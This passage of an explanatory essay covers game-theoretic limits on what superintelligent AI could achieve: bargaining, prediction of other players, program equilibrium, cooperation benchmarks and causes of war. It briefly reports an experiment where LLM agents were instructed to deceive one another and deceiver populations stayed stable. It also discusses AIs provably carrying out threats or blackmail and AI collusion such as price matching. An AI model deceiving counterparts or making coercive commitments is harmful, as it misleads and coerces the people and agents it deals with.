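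Several papers cited by Garratt and Pycia show that the loss also shrinks when there are many traders. With a thousand buyers and a thousand sellers, a trader who exaggerates barely moves the market price and so gains little. This helps in markets for ordinary goods, but not in a wage dispute between one employer and one union.

Public goods, which everyone can use whether or not they pay, can be harder to provide in larger groups. Each person has a reason to understate how much they value a new flood barrier and leave others to pay, and in a large group one person's report hardly affects whether the barrier is built. Kosenok and Severinov cite a 1990 result by George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite in which the chance of providing the public good falls towards zero as the group grows, under any feasible mechanism. Many of the problems people most hope AI will solve, such as pollution, are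 public goods problems.

### AI delegates

People find it tiring to price many bundles, but an AI delegate could question them in ordinary language and then submit detailed bids on their behalf. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) tests this in simulated auctions of six items, such as electronics or jams. It compares several kinds of delegate by how often each had to consult its bidder before the auction reached 75% of the maximum total value.

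| Delegate | Consultations needed |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm that asks about specific bundles | About 10 |
| Language model that also estimates values it has not asked about | 4 |
| The same, but starting with one open question | 2 |

The language model needs fewer questions because it starts with a lot of information about what people tend to want. For example, someone buying headphones for a commute probably doesn't need two pairs. Nisan and Segal say any practical method needs this kind of advance knowledge, so the result is consistent with their bound. The advantage was in reaching a good approximation. To learn a bidder's values exactly, a hybrid that switched from the language model to the standard algorithm needed about ten more consultations than the standard algorithm alone.

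The evidence is still limited because six items form only 63 bundles, the bidders were language models, and Huang and colleagues assumed that bidders were honest with their delegates. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) reports similar benefits for assigning students to courses, and recommends careful testing before any university uses the method.

Delegates help when people have too much information to report, but they don't remove the incentive to misreport it. A delegate that serves only its client would understate how much the client values a good whenever doing so benefits the client. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to bargaining between AIs as well as between people.

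In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models from 2025 bargain with each other 15,000 times over items from Craigslist and Amazon. Each model knew only its own limit price. The most successful seller opened far above its cost and then conceded gradually, which gave it the largest share of the gains and the most deals. Buyers that made quick concessions revealed how much they would pay and got the worst prices and the fewest deals.

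Even the best models missed some worthwhile trades. The theorem predicts some unavoidable loss here, since the limit prices for each item were independent and their ranges overlapped, but the results do not show how much of the loss came from poor bargaining. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites evidence that language models are more inclined than people to reach agreement, which makes bargaining more efficient but may make the outcomes less equal.

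That willingness to agree may not last if companies train delegates to win. When Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples of good bargaining, the models' share of the gains roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Further training by trial and error reversed the drop in deals, but also some of the increase in the models' share.

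## Predicting other players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal mixed strategy guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. In most other games, the best choice depends on what the other players do. The argument's fourth premise is that an AI's solutions would work against the people, companies, states and AIs it faces, so it requires the AI to predict what they will do.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

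In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so the target cannot exceed 66.7, and there is no good reason to choose anything higher. If everyone realises this, the average is at most 66.7 and the target at most 44.4. Repeating this reasoning brings the target down to 0, and everyone choosing 0 is the only equilibrium when players may choose any number in the range.

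People do not play this way. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev et al., 2025) reports that in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment, groups of 15 to 18 undergraduates chose 36.7 on average. Nobody chose 0. Someone who joined 17 such students would have done best to choose 24. An AI that chose the equilibrium, 0, would have lost to anyone who chose a number from 1 to 46.

With only two players, two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so choosing 0 never loses and neither player needs to predict the other's choice. Yet in a 2008 experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of the audience at conferences on economic and psychological decision-making chose 0.

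### Levels of reasoning

Level-k theory explains the results by how many steps ahead people think. Level-0 players do not think strategically and pick any number, which gives an average of 50. Level-1 players make the best reply to level 0, level-2 players make the best reply to level 1, and so on. The table leaves out the small effect of a player's own choice on the average.

| Level | Choice | Distance from 24, the best choice against Nagel's students |
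|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 on average | 26 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 2 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 14 |
| No limit | 0 | 24 |

Thinking more than two steps ahead made a player less likely to win. A player does best by thinking one step further than the others, which requires knowing how many steps they will think. If 30% of a group are at level 0, 40% at level 1 and 30% at level 2, the average guess is 35 and the winning number is about 23. If everyone is at level 2, the winning number is about 15.

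The mix of levels varies between groups and changes with experience. In groups of 18, first-year economics students averaged 29 and people at game theory conferences averaged 19. When the same people play several rounds and learn the results, their numbers fall towards 0. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite a 2025 finding that people with high cognitive ability choose numbers closer to 0, while people with good judgement choose fairly low numbers but are less likely to choose 0 itself.

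### Language models as predictors

Alekseenko and colleagues described groups from earlier experiments to five language models and asked each model 50 times what number it would choose. The table compares the models' average answers with two-thirds of the average number people in each group had chosen.

| | Undergraduates from various faculties | First-year economics students | Game theory conference audience |
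|---|---|---|---|
| Winning number | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 26.1 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 23.7 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 23.3 | 7.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 15.9 | 0.7 |

All five models chose lower numbers against the game theorists than against the economics students, so they took some account of their opponents. Llama came closest to the equilibrium and would have done worst against two of the three groups. But the answers also changed when the researchers reworded the description of the undergraduates' game. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22 to 34, and Gemini's fell from 15 to 7.

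More recent models are not clearly better at predicting other players. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie et al., 2026) tested 20 models on records of people playing economic games online. In the guessing game, the best models, including GPT-4.1 from 2025, won 17% of their sessions against recorded human choices. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, won 10%. How good 17% is depends on how many people were in each session, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing the models.

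Predicting what a particular person would do was also hard. In the prisoner's dilemma, when the models were given a person's earlier rounds, the most accurate one, Claude Opus 5, still got 23% of next moves wrong. When they were given only the person's choices in other games, the best model was wrong 44% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The leading general-purpose models also made people seem too alike. Across the benchmark's tasks, their predictions varied only 53% to 70% as much as real people's answers.

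The best evidence that AI can predict people comes from Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*. They started with a game in which two players each ask for an amount of money and receive it, plus a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. They gave GPT-4o instructions describing different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mix of instructions that best reproduced a set of fewer than 200 human choices. They then generated 883,320 new games, picked 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play those.

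On average, the instructed GPT-4o assigned 1.38 times as much probability to people's choices as Nash equilibrium did. The ratio was 1.48 against a standard model based on levels of reasoning and 1.54 against GPT-4o without the instructions. Because the games were new and the sample random, this is good evidence that, even without data on a game, AI can predict people's choices better than equilibrium theory. But the evidence covers only people's first moves in one broad family of games.

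Later moves may be harder to predict because people change how they play. In a public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every player, which helps the group but leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then gradually give less. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) found that simulated players based on Qwen 2.5 models kept their contributions steady or raised them. This is weak evidence about the best current models, since the paper is a working draft and the largest model it tested has only 32 billion parameters.

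People may also behave differently when they know they are facing an AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people in a three-player guessing game chose lower numbers, and more often 0, against ChatGPT and Claude than against other people. Both models chose 50. An AI that learned only from games between people would have misjudged how these people played against it.

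### Opponents who adapt

An AI can learn about a particular opponent by playing against it repeatedly. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg et al., 2026) compared people and language models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 found the patterns sooner than people did and won more often. But neither the people nor the models did much better than chance against the most complex program that followed a fixed pattern.

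Those programs did not change their patterns when they started losing. Matching pennies illustrates what happens when both players adapt. Each player shows heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Suppose both players predict the next round correctly and each has a single best move. If A is about to show heads, B foresees this and shows tails. But A foresees the tails and so should show tails, not heads. The same contradiction arises if A is about to show tails, so at least one prediction must be wrong.

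The players could avoid this by randomising, but a perfectly rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. This requires the opponent to show heads with one exact probability, which depends on the first player's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs and so cannot work out that probability. They prove that in some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, and stress that this is true of every learning rule.

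However, the result depends on perfect rationality. Foster and Young showed in 2003 that players who are only almost rational can stay close to equilibrium most of the time if they test their theories about each other and replace those that fail.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who introduced regret matching, call a learning rule uncoupled if the way a player adjusts does not depend on the other players' payoffs. Players have to use uncoupled rules when payoffs are private. A player who follows one reacts identically in any two games in which their own payoffs and the history of play are the same, even if the games have different equilibria. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic uncoupled rule leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Uncoupled rules with random experimentation can succeed, but the communication bounds described earlier imply that they take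 exponentially many rounds in some games with many players.

A more intelligent learner cannot avoid the limits set by these theorems, because they cover every rule of the relevant kind. Knowing the other players' payoffs would help, but an AI may not be able to get that information.

### The grain of truth problem

Suppose that each player starts with a list of strategies the opponent might use, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities after every round. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play approaches an equilibrium, if both make the best reply to their beliefs and each gives a positive probability to the strategy the other is really using. Game theorists call this last condition a "grain of truth".

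This condition is hard to meet. If each player in matching pennies assumes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability, both are wrong, because both are adapting. They could add adaptive strategies to the list of strategies they consider possible, but the best reply to the longer list may not be on it. The theoretical agent AIXI has the same problem when its opponent is another AIXI.

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein published a solution in 2016. Their agents can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability above p?", even if the program itself consults the oracle. The difficult case is a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 50% and then does the opposite. The oracle would be wrong if it always answered "yes" or always answered "no", so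 it answers at random, and the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow either answer when the probability is exactly p, so neither is a mistake.

With this oracle, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein define a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs about the set. Agents that always make the best reply may fail to learn, because they can stop exploring too early. But agents converge to an approximate equilibrium if they repeatedly pick a theory at random, in proportion to its probability, and act on it for a while.

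No computer can run the oracle exactly, although programs can approximate it ever more closely. The result shows that equally powerful agents can in principle learn to predict each other, but it does not give either of them an advantage.

### Two agents that simulate each other

An AI could try to predict an opponent by running a copy of it, but two AIs, A and B, can't both do this to completion. If A simulates B's entire decision and then takes at least one more step to make its own, A takes more steps than B. If B does the same with A, B must also take more steps than A. Both can't be true, so neither ever decides. At least one of them has to stop its simulation early and guess, or reason about the other's code without running it, as some programs designed to cooperate do.

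For similar reasons, an AI that easily predicts people may have no advantage over an equally capable AI. In the guessing game, an AI that can think a thousand steps ahead can stay one step ahead of a person who stops at two, but two such AIs cannot each be one step ahead of the other. If two rival states had equally good AI advisers, each state might understand the other's people very well but still struggle to predict what the other's government would do on its AI's recommendation.

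If one AI has a copy of another's code and much more computing power, it may be able to finish a simulation that the other cannot. The advantage comes from being ahead of the opponent, which being far ahead of humans does not guarantee.

### Random play

Even a complete simulation cannot predict a truly random choice. If A chooses in matching pennies by tossing a fair coin and keeps the result hidden, B wins half the rounds on average whatever B does. This holds even if B is a superintelligent AI with a perfect copy of A's brain, because B could predict that A would toss a coin but not how it would land.

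People who rely on their own judgement are easier to beat. Wang and colleagues note that people tend to start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, and that their later moves depend on who won the previous round. A person playing such a game against an AI would do better to choose moves by rolling a die.

Random play is a good defence in zero-sum games, but it can lead to worse outcomes when the players share interests, as in the bargaining game between companies A and B.

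### Ismail's impossibility theorem

Ismail argues that, under three conditions, a superhuman AI cannot exist. This applies to the definition of "superhuman" given earlier, under which people never outscore the AI in any game and experts never judge its play to be below average. The conditions are:

- **Freedom of the mind.** Nobody else can control or copy the person's brain, so the AI cannot always predict what the person will do.
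- **Access.** The person can read the AI's code and therefore knows its strategy at every point in the game.
- **Rationality.** The person chooses whatever earns them the most against that strategy.

The proof uses a long centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. These are the payoffs in an example with ten turns.

| When the game stops | First player | Second player |
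|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Turn 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Turn 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Turn 4 | 3 | 6 |
| … | … | … |
| Turn 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Turn 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Nobody stops | 12 | 11 |

Applied to this example, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the AI expects both players to make the best reply at every turn, it stops on turn 1 when it moves first. Experts would judge this to be below average, because people usually continue and earn much more.
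2. Stopping on turn 1 with a probability above 75% is also below average. The AI would then earn less than 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 12 = 4.5, and Ismail's benchmark is half the number of turns, here 5. A superhuman AI must therefore continue at least 25% of the time.
3. The person knows the AI's strategy and makes the best reply. If the AI plans to stop on turn 7, for example, the person stops on turn 6 and gets 8, while the AI gets 5.
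4. The AI cannot adapt to this in advance, because it cannot predict the person. If both were making best replies, the game would end on turn 1.
5. The players repeat the game and swap roles, and the person outscores the AI. This contradicts the definition, so the AI was not superhuman.

The argument works if the AI has a fixed stopping point, but it seems to have a gap when the AI randomises. Suppose the AI, when it moves second, stops on turn 2 with 60% probability and otherwise never stops. When it moves first, it does the same on turn 3. The payoffs near the end are so large that the person's best reply is to never stop when moving first, and to stop only on turn 10 when moving second.

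| | AI's average | Person's average |
|---|---|---|
| Person moves first | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| AI moves first | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| Total | 12.8 | 12.0 |

The AI outscores the person, even though the person knows the AI's strategy and plays the best reply to it. The AI averages 6.4 per game, above the benchmark of 5.

A person who cared only about outscoring this AI could stop at the first opportunity in both roles. They would win by 6 points to 2 without needing to read the AI's code or be unpredictable, but would earn only half as much as before. The theorem therefore depends heavily on how Ismail defines "superhuman". In this game, no player can earn as much as people usually do and also be certain that no opponent will outscore them.

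The three conditions also differ in how realistic they are. Freedom of the mind is plausible if it means only that the AI's predictions cannot always be right, since a person who sees a prediction can choose to do something else. But an AI can do well without perfect predictions. Ismail recommends strict regulation of digital copies of human brains, which would help preserve freedom of the mind.

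Access is harder to get. Many companies keep their best models secret, and even with the code, predicting what a superintelligent AI will do may take as much computing power as running it. Ismail accepts that without access, a superhuman AI may be possible, and recommends making AI research widely available.

The condition that players are rational is also hard to meet, since 90% of students failed to choose 0 in the two-player guessing game. People could ask another AI to work out the best reply, but the contest would then be between two AIs.

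### Super-Nash performance

In other work, Ismail studies how players could do better than in Nash equilibrium in games where they can gain together. *One for all, all for one* (Ismail, 2019) gives this example, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Column player picks left | Column player picks centre | Column player picks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row player picks top | 100, 100 | 100, 105 | 0, 0 |
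| Row player picks middle | 105, 100 | 95, 95 | 0, 210 |
| Row player picks bottom | 0, 0 | 210, 0 | 5, 5 |

The only Nash equilibrium is bottom and right, where each player gets 5. Top and left gives each player 100 but is not an equilibrium because either could gain 5 by deviating. Ismail points out that this would not hurt the other player, who would still get 100. The column player could reduce the row player's payoff to 0 by switching to the right column, but their own payoff would also fall from 100 to 0.

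His alternative to Nash equilibrium, called optimin, ignores deviations that do not benefit the player who makes them. For each combination of strategies, it finds the least each player could get if the other player either kept the same strategy or switched to one that gave that other player more. It then selects the combinations where neither player's worst case can improve without making the other's worse. In this game, it selects top and left.

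In *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), a combination of strategies achieves super-Nash performance if every player does at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium, even if the others make profitable deviations. The paper proves that optimin achieves this in every game, and cites experiments in which people do better than Nash equilibrium when they can gain from cooperating. According to King's College London, the work appeared in the *International Economic Review*, and Ismail considers optimin as large an improvement over Nash equilibrium as Nash's idea was over earlier concepts.

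That seems too strong a claim about practical advice, because the guarantee still depends on what the other player expects. If the column player expects the row player to choose the middle row, the right column looks best, with a payoff of 210. A row player who sticks to the top row then gets 0.

Optimin also adds nothing in two-player zero-sum games, where it coincides with Nash equilibrium. It doesn't settle the bargaining game between companies A and B either. Both the outcome that gives A 7 and B 3 and the reverse satisfy it, so each company still has to predict whether the other will bargain hard.

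## Commitment and cooperation

In the bargaining game, companies A and B do badly when they fail to predict each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players have nothing to predict, yet both still do badly. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 to spend. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, and each values a dollar spent on cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units. If neither cares about the other's town, the payoffs in thousands of units are:

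| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 cleans its town |
|---|---|---|
| Fund 1 gives to climate | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| Fund 1 cleans its town | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Each fund earns 10 more by cleaning its own town, whatever the other does. Both therefore do so and get 30 each, although they would get 40 each if neither did. This equilibrium is easy to find, and a superintelligent adviser to either fund would usually still have to recommend cleaning its own town.

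There may be an exception if both funds use copies of the same AI. Each copy could reason that the other will make the same choice, so giving to climate leads to 40 and cleaning the town leads to 30. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice is evidence about the other's but does not cause it.

Giving the players nearly identical goals does not guarantee cooperation either. Suppose two AI agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower quality, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Whenever both choose the same quality above 0, either one gains by dropping a level, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2. Conitzer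 and Oesterheld note that the bonus can be as small as we like relative to the quality if the agents can choose among enough levels.

### Changing the game

More intelligence helps in such cases only if it changes the game. The simplest change is a binding contract with side payments. Suppose the funds agree that if one cleans its town while the other gives to climate, the first must pay the second 15. If the other fund gives to climate, giving to climate then earns 40, compared with 35 for cleaning the town. If the other fund cleans its town, giving to climate earns 35, compared with 30 for cleaning the town, so giving to climate is better in both cases. Both funds have to sign the contract, and a court has to be able to see where the money went and enforce the payment.

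A trustworthy mediator can achieve the same result without payments, and it doesn't need to be clever. The funds may delegate their decisions to a mediator that follows a public rule. If both delegate, it gives all the money to climate, and if only one does, it cleans that fund's town. A fund that delegates gets 40 if the other delegates too, and otherwise does as well as if it had cleaned its own town.

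Repetition can help too, as the folk theorem implies. If a betrayed fund never cooperates again, the betrayer gains 10 once and loses 10 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if there is always at least a 50% chance of another round, but many worse outcomes are equilibria too. Cooperation can also be fragile. In a 2015 model of people who hear about betrayals through a social network, a small change in the conditions could switch everyone from cooperating to not cooperating. Repetition can't help in games that happen only once, such as a nuclear war.

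Players can sometimes prepare for a one-off game by giving up options in small steps. Two states might take turns dismantling warheads, each checking the other's last step before taking its own. Deciding whether such a sequence can reach a good outcome is NP-hard in general, so better algorithms might help here. But the states also need a reliable way to check each step.

### Programs that read each other

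Tennenholtz (2004) showed in *Program Equilibrium* that players can cooperate even in a single round if each submits a computer program that can read the other's text. The program he proposed cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects.

If both funds submit this program, both give to climate and get 40. If one fund submits any other program, the other fund cleans its own town, and the first gets at most 30. Neither can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

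An extra space or a renamed variable is enough to break the agreement, because the texts then differ and both programs defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) warn in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that a population of such programs would resemble a war between incompatible cliques. AIs that manage different funds would probably have different code even if both were willing to cooperate.

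A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates without simulating with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its choice. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and every level above copies that choice. A fund that submitted "always clean the town" instead would face cooperation only 1% of the time and average 30.2. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), this method does not generally work with three or more players.

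### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot will cooperate with programs written in a different style or language, and no opponent can exploit it as long as the logic it uses proves only true statements.

It is not obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Both defecting seems just as consistent as both cooperating. But they do cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem: if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Here, P is the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument runs as follows:

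1. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can establish this by examining the programs.
2. Logicians can construct a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true".
3. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of P, so by step 1, P is true.
4. Step 3 has shown that if L is provable, then P is true. That is exactly what L states, so L now has a proof.
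5. Since L is provable, step 3 gives P. Both FairBots can find this proof, and both cooperate.

The programs don't get stuck on both defecting because they look for proofs of cooperation, not of defection.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against programs that always cooperate. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a program that is best overall.

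Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two programs of this kind still cooperate if each searches all proofs up to a large enough length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) checks the theory of such limited programs in Lean and also studies programs that have only partial information about each other. In its prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread.

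### Is this the code that runs?

For any of these programs to work, each player must be able to read the other's code and know that it is the code that will run. Tennenholtz assumes a shared computer that runs both programs. Rival states with AIs in their own data centres have no such computer. One state could publish a cooperative program and run another, or its officials could overrule the program at the last moment. A digital fingerprint can show that a file has not changed, but it cannot show that the program in that file controls the state's missiles.

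Another difficulty is that FairBot needs a proof of how the other player will behave, and nobody can produce one for a large neural network. An AI could avoid this by writing a short program to make the decision for it. The players would then need to verify only that program and the machine that runs it.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can read and write such programs. The researchers showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. An error rate of one in eight would be too high for an arms agreement, though models from late 2026 would probably do better.

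Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for each other over ten rounds of revision. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. They used the results to simulate a population in which more successful types spread. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. Perfect access to each other's code therefore made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it.

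### Which changes work for AI agents

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), is the best comparison of ways to change the game. It tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where individual and collective interests conflict, and instructed each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0% means the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows what happens if users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

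| Change to the game | Average payoff | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, whose own recent moves and earlier partners' recent moves are visible | 23% | Not measured |
| New partners, whose own recent moves are visible | 32% | Not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with side payments | 80% | 100% |

In the unmodified games, the newer models nearly always defected. The oldest model, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned less as a result. This fits the theory, since a better reasoner should defect more reliably in a one-shot dilemma.

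All of these changes allow full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences come from how the models behaved. The top three have a clear advantage over the unchanged game, but their order is uncertain because their error margins overlap. The models designed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use. Some models benefited more than others. Under contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114%, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 56%.

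These results are encouraging for trade between AI agents on a platform that can enforce agreements. They are weaker evidence about rival states, because the software in the experiment always carried out the contracts and nobody could cheat the mediator.

### Why rational states go to war

Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is worth $30 on average to each state, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fearon considers three reasons why rational states might fail to agree on any such split: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

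Fearon sets aside irrational leaders, as well as leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. An AI adviser might correct a leader's mistakes, but it would do little about a leader who correctly expects to benefit. He considers such cases very important in practice.

If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. They may disagree about who would win because war is complicated and their analysts draw different conclusions from the same facts. Fearon excludes this kind of disagreement from his theory because perfectly rational analysts would agree. But a trusted AI could probably help most here, because the disagreement would disappear if both sides accepted its forecast.

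States may also disagree because they have secrets. Before war began in 1904, Russian leaders were confident of beating Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about the quality of its own army. If Japan had announced this, Russia would have had no reason to believe it, and explaining its plan of attack could have ruined the plan. An AI mediator might examine both sides' plans in confidence and reveal only the odds. Both governments would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets, and even the odds would reveal something about those secrets.

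A state's willingness to fight is harder to inspect than its weapons. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". States gain by exaggerating their resolve, so their warnings carry little information. A mediator who asks them how willing they are to fight faces the Myerson–Satterthwaite problem. States can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops, but that can make war more likely.

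Better information does not always make peace more likely. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

**Commitment problems.** States can fight even when they know everything about each other. Suppose that in Fearon's example, whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55, so each state needs at least $55 to keep the peace, and no split of the $100 can satisfy both. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often this large, but smaller ones still leave fewer deals that both sides would keep. AI monitoring that gave early warning of an attack could reduce the advantage of striking first.

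A shift in power creates a similar problem. Suppose state A has a 30% chance of winning a war today but will soon have a 70% chance. War destroys a fifth of what the two states are dividing, and both care mainly about the long run.

- If B attacks now, it can expect 70% of what remains, which is 56% of the original total.
- If B waits, A will be able to demand 56%, which leaves B with 44%.
- If A promised to take only 40% forever, both would do better than by fighting now. But once A was strong, it would gain by breaking the promise.

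B therefore attacks, although neither state has misunderstood anything. By Powell's formula, B attacks in this example whenever A's chance of winning will rise by more than 25 percentage points. Better analysis would not help, but A might avoid war by limiting its growth in a way B could verify. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems also create a significant risk of pre-emptive war in the lead-up to advanced AI. If AI makes one state much stronger very quickly, it could cause the kind of shift Powell describes.

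**Indivisible stakes.** Two states may want a holy site or a throne that they cannot split. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing because states can usually offer money, link the issue to others, or take turns. Powell argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. If A had a 60% chance of winning a war, the states could instead hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting the site. Each state would have the same chance of getting it as in a war, without fighting.

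An AI could help states in a dispute agree on their odds of winning a war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes how they could settle the dispute with a draw from a war simulator that both trust. But the loser of the draw might still prefer to fight, so somebody has to make the result binding.

### Commitments to threaten

AIs might solve some of these problems if they could make promises that others can verify. An AI might be able to do this by showing its code, whereas a person cannot show others their intentions directly. State A could then let a program that provably never takes more than 40% make a future decision, provided A could not replace the program later.

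The same ability would make threats more effective. In the bargaining game, if company A is the first to prove that it will bargain hard, B does best to bargain soft, and A gets 7. B has the same reason to commit first. If both commit to bargaining hard before seeing the other's commitment, the deal collapses and both get nothing. Clifton calls this danger a "commitment race" and notes that AIs or the people overseeing them may want to commit as early as possible.

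Credible commitment can also make blackmail more effective. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the blackmailer worse off, so a victim may suspect a bluff. The threat is harder to ignore if the blackmailer has an AI that would provably carry it out. Courts generally don't enforce promises to hurt people, but a computer can carry out a threat just as it can a trade agreement. The potential victim could remove the reason for the threat by committing first to never giving in, but only if the blackmailer learned of this in time.

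Transparency may let a state that monitors its rival closely notice a dangerous commitment before it is complete. But a commitment puts pressure only on those who can see it, so transparency also gives the rival much of its reason to make one.

Readable code alone also does little to narrow down the possible outcomes. Tennenholtz proves a counterpart of the folk theorem for games played once, and in the bargaining game the program equilibria include both the even split and a split of 7 for A and 3 for B. Even successful cooperation may hurt outsiders. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match their competitors' prices. No shop can then win customers by cutting prices, so all of them can charge as much as a monopolist would.

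### Limits on fair collective choice

Suppose that a group has solved its commitment problems and will accept whatever a trusted AI decides. The AI still needs a rule for turning people's wishes into a decision. Suppose three parties rank three peace plans as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Party 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Party 3 | Z | X | Y |

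Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Whichever plan the AI picks, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a flaw of majority voting. With three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all these conditions:

- It gives a consistent group ranking whatever the individual rankings are.
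- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

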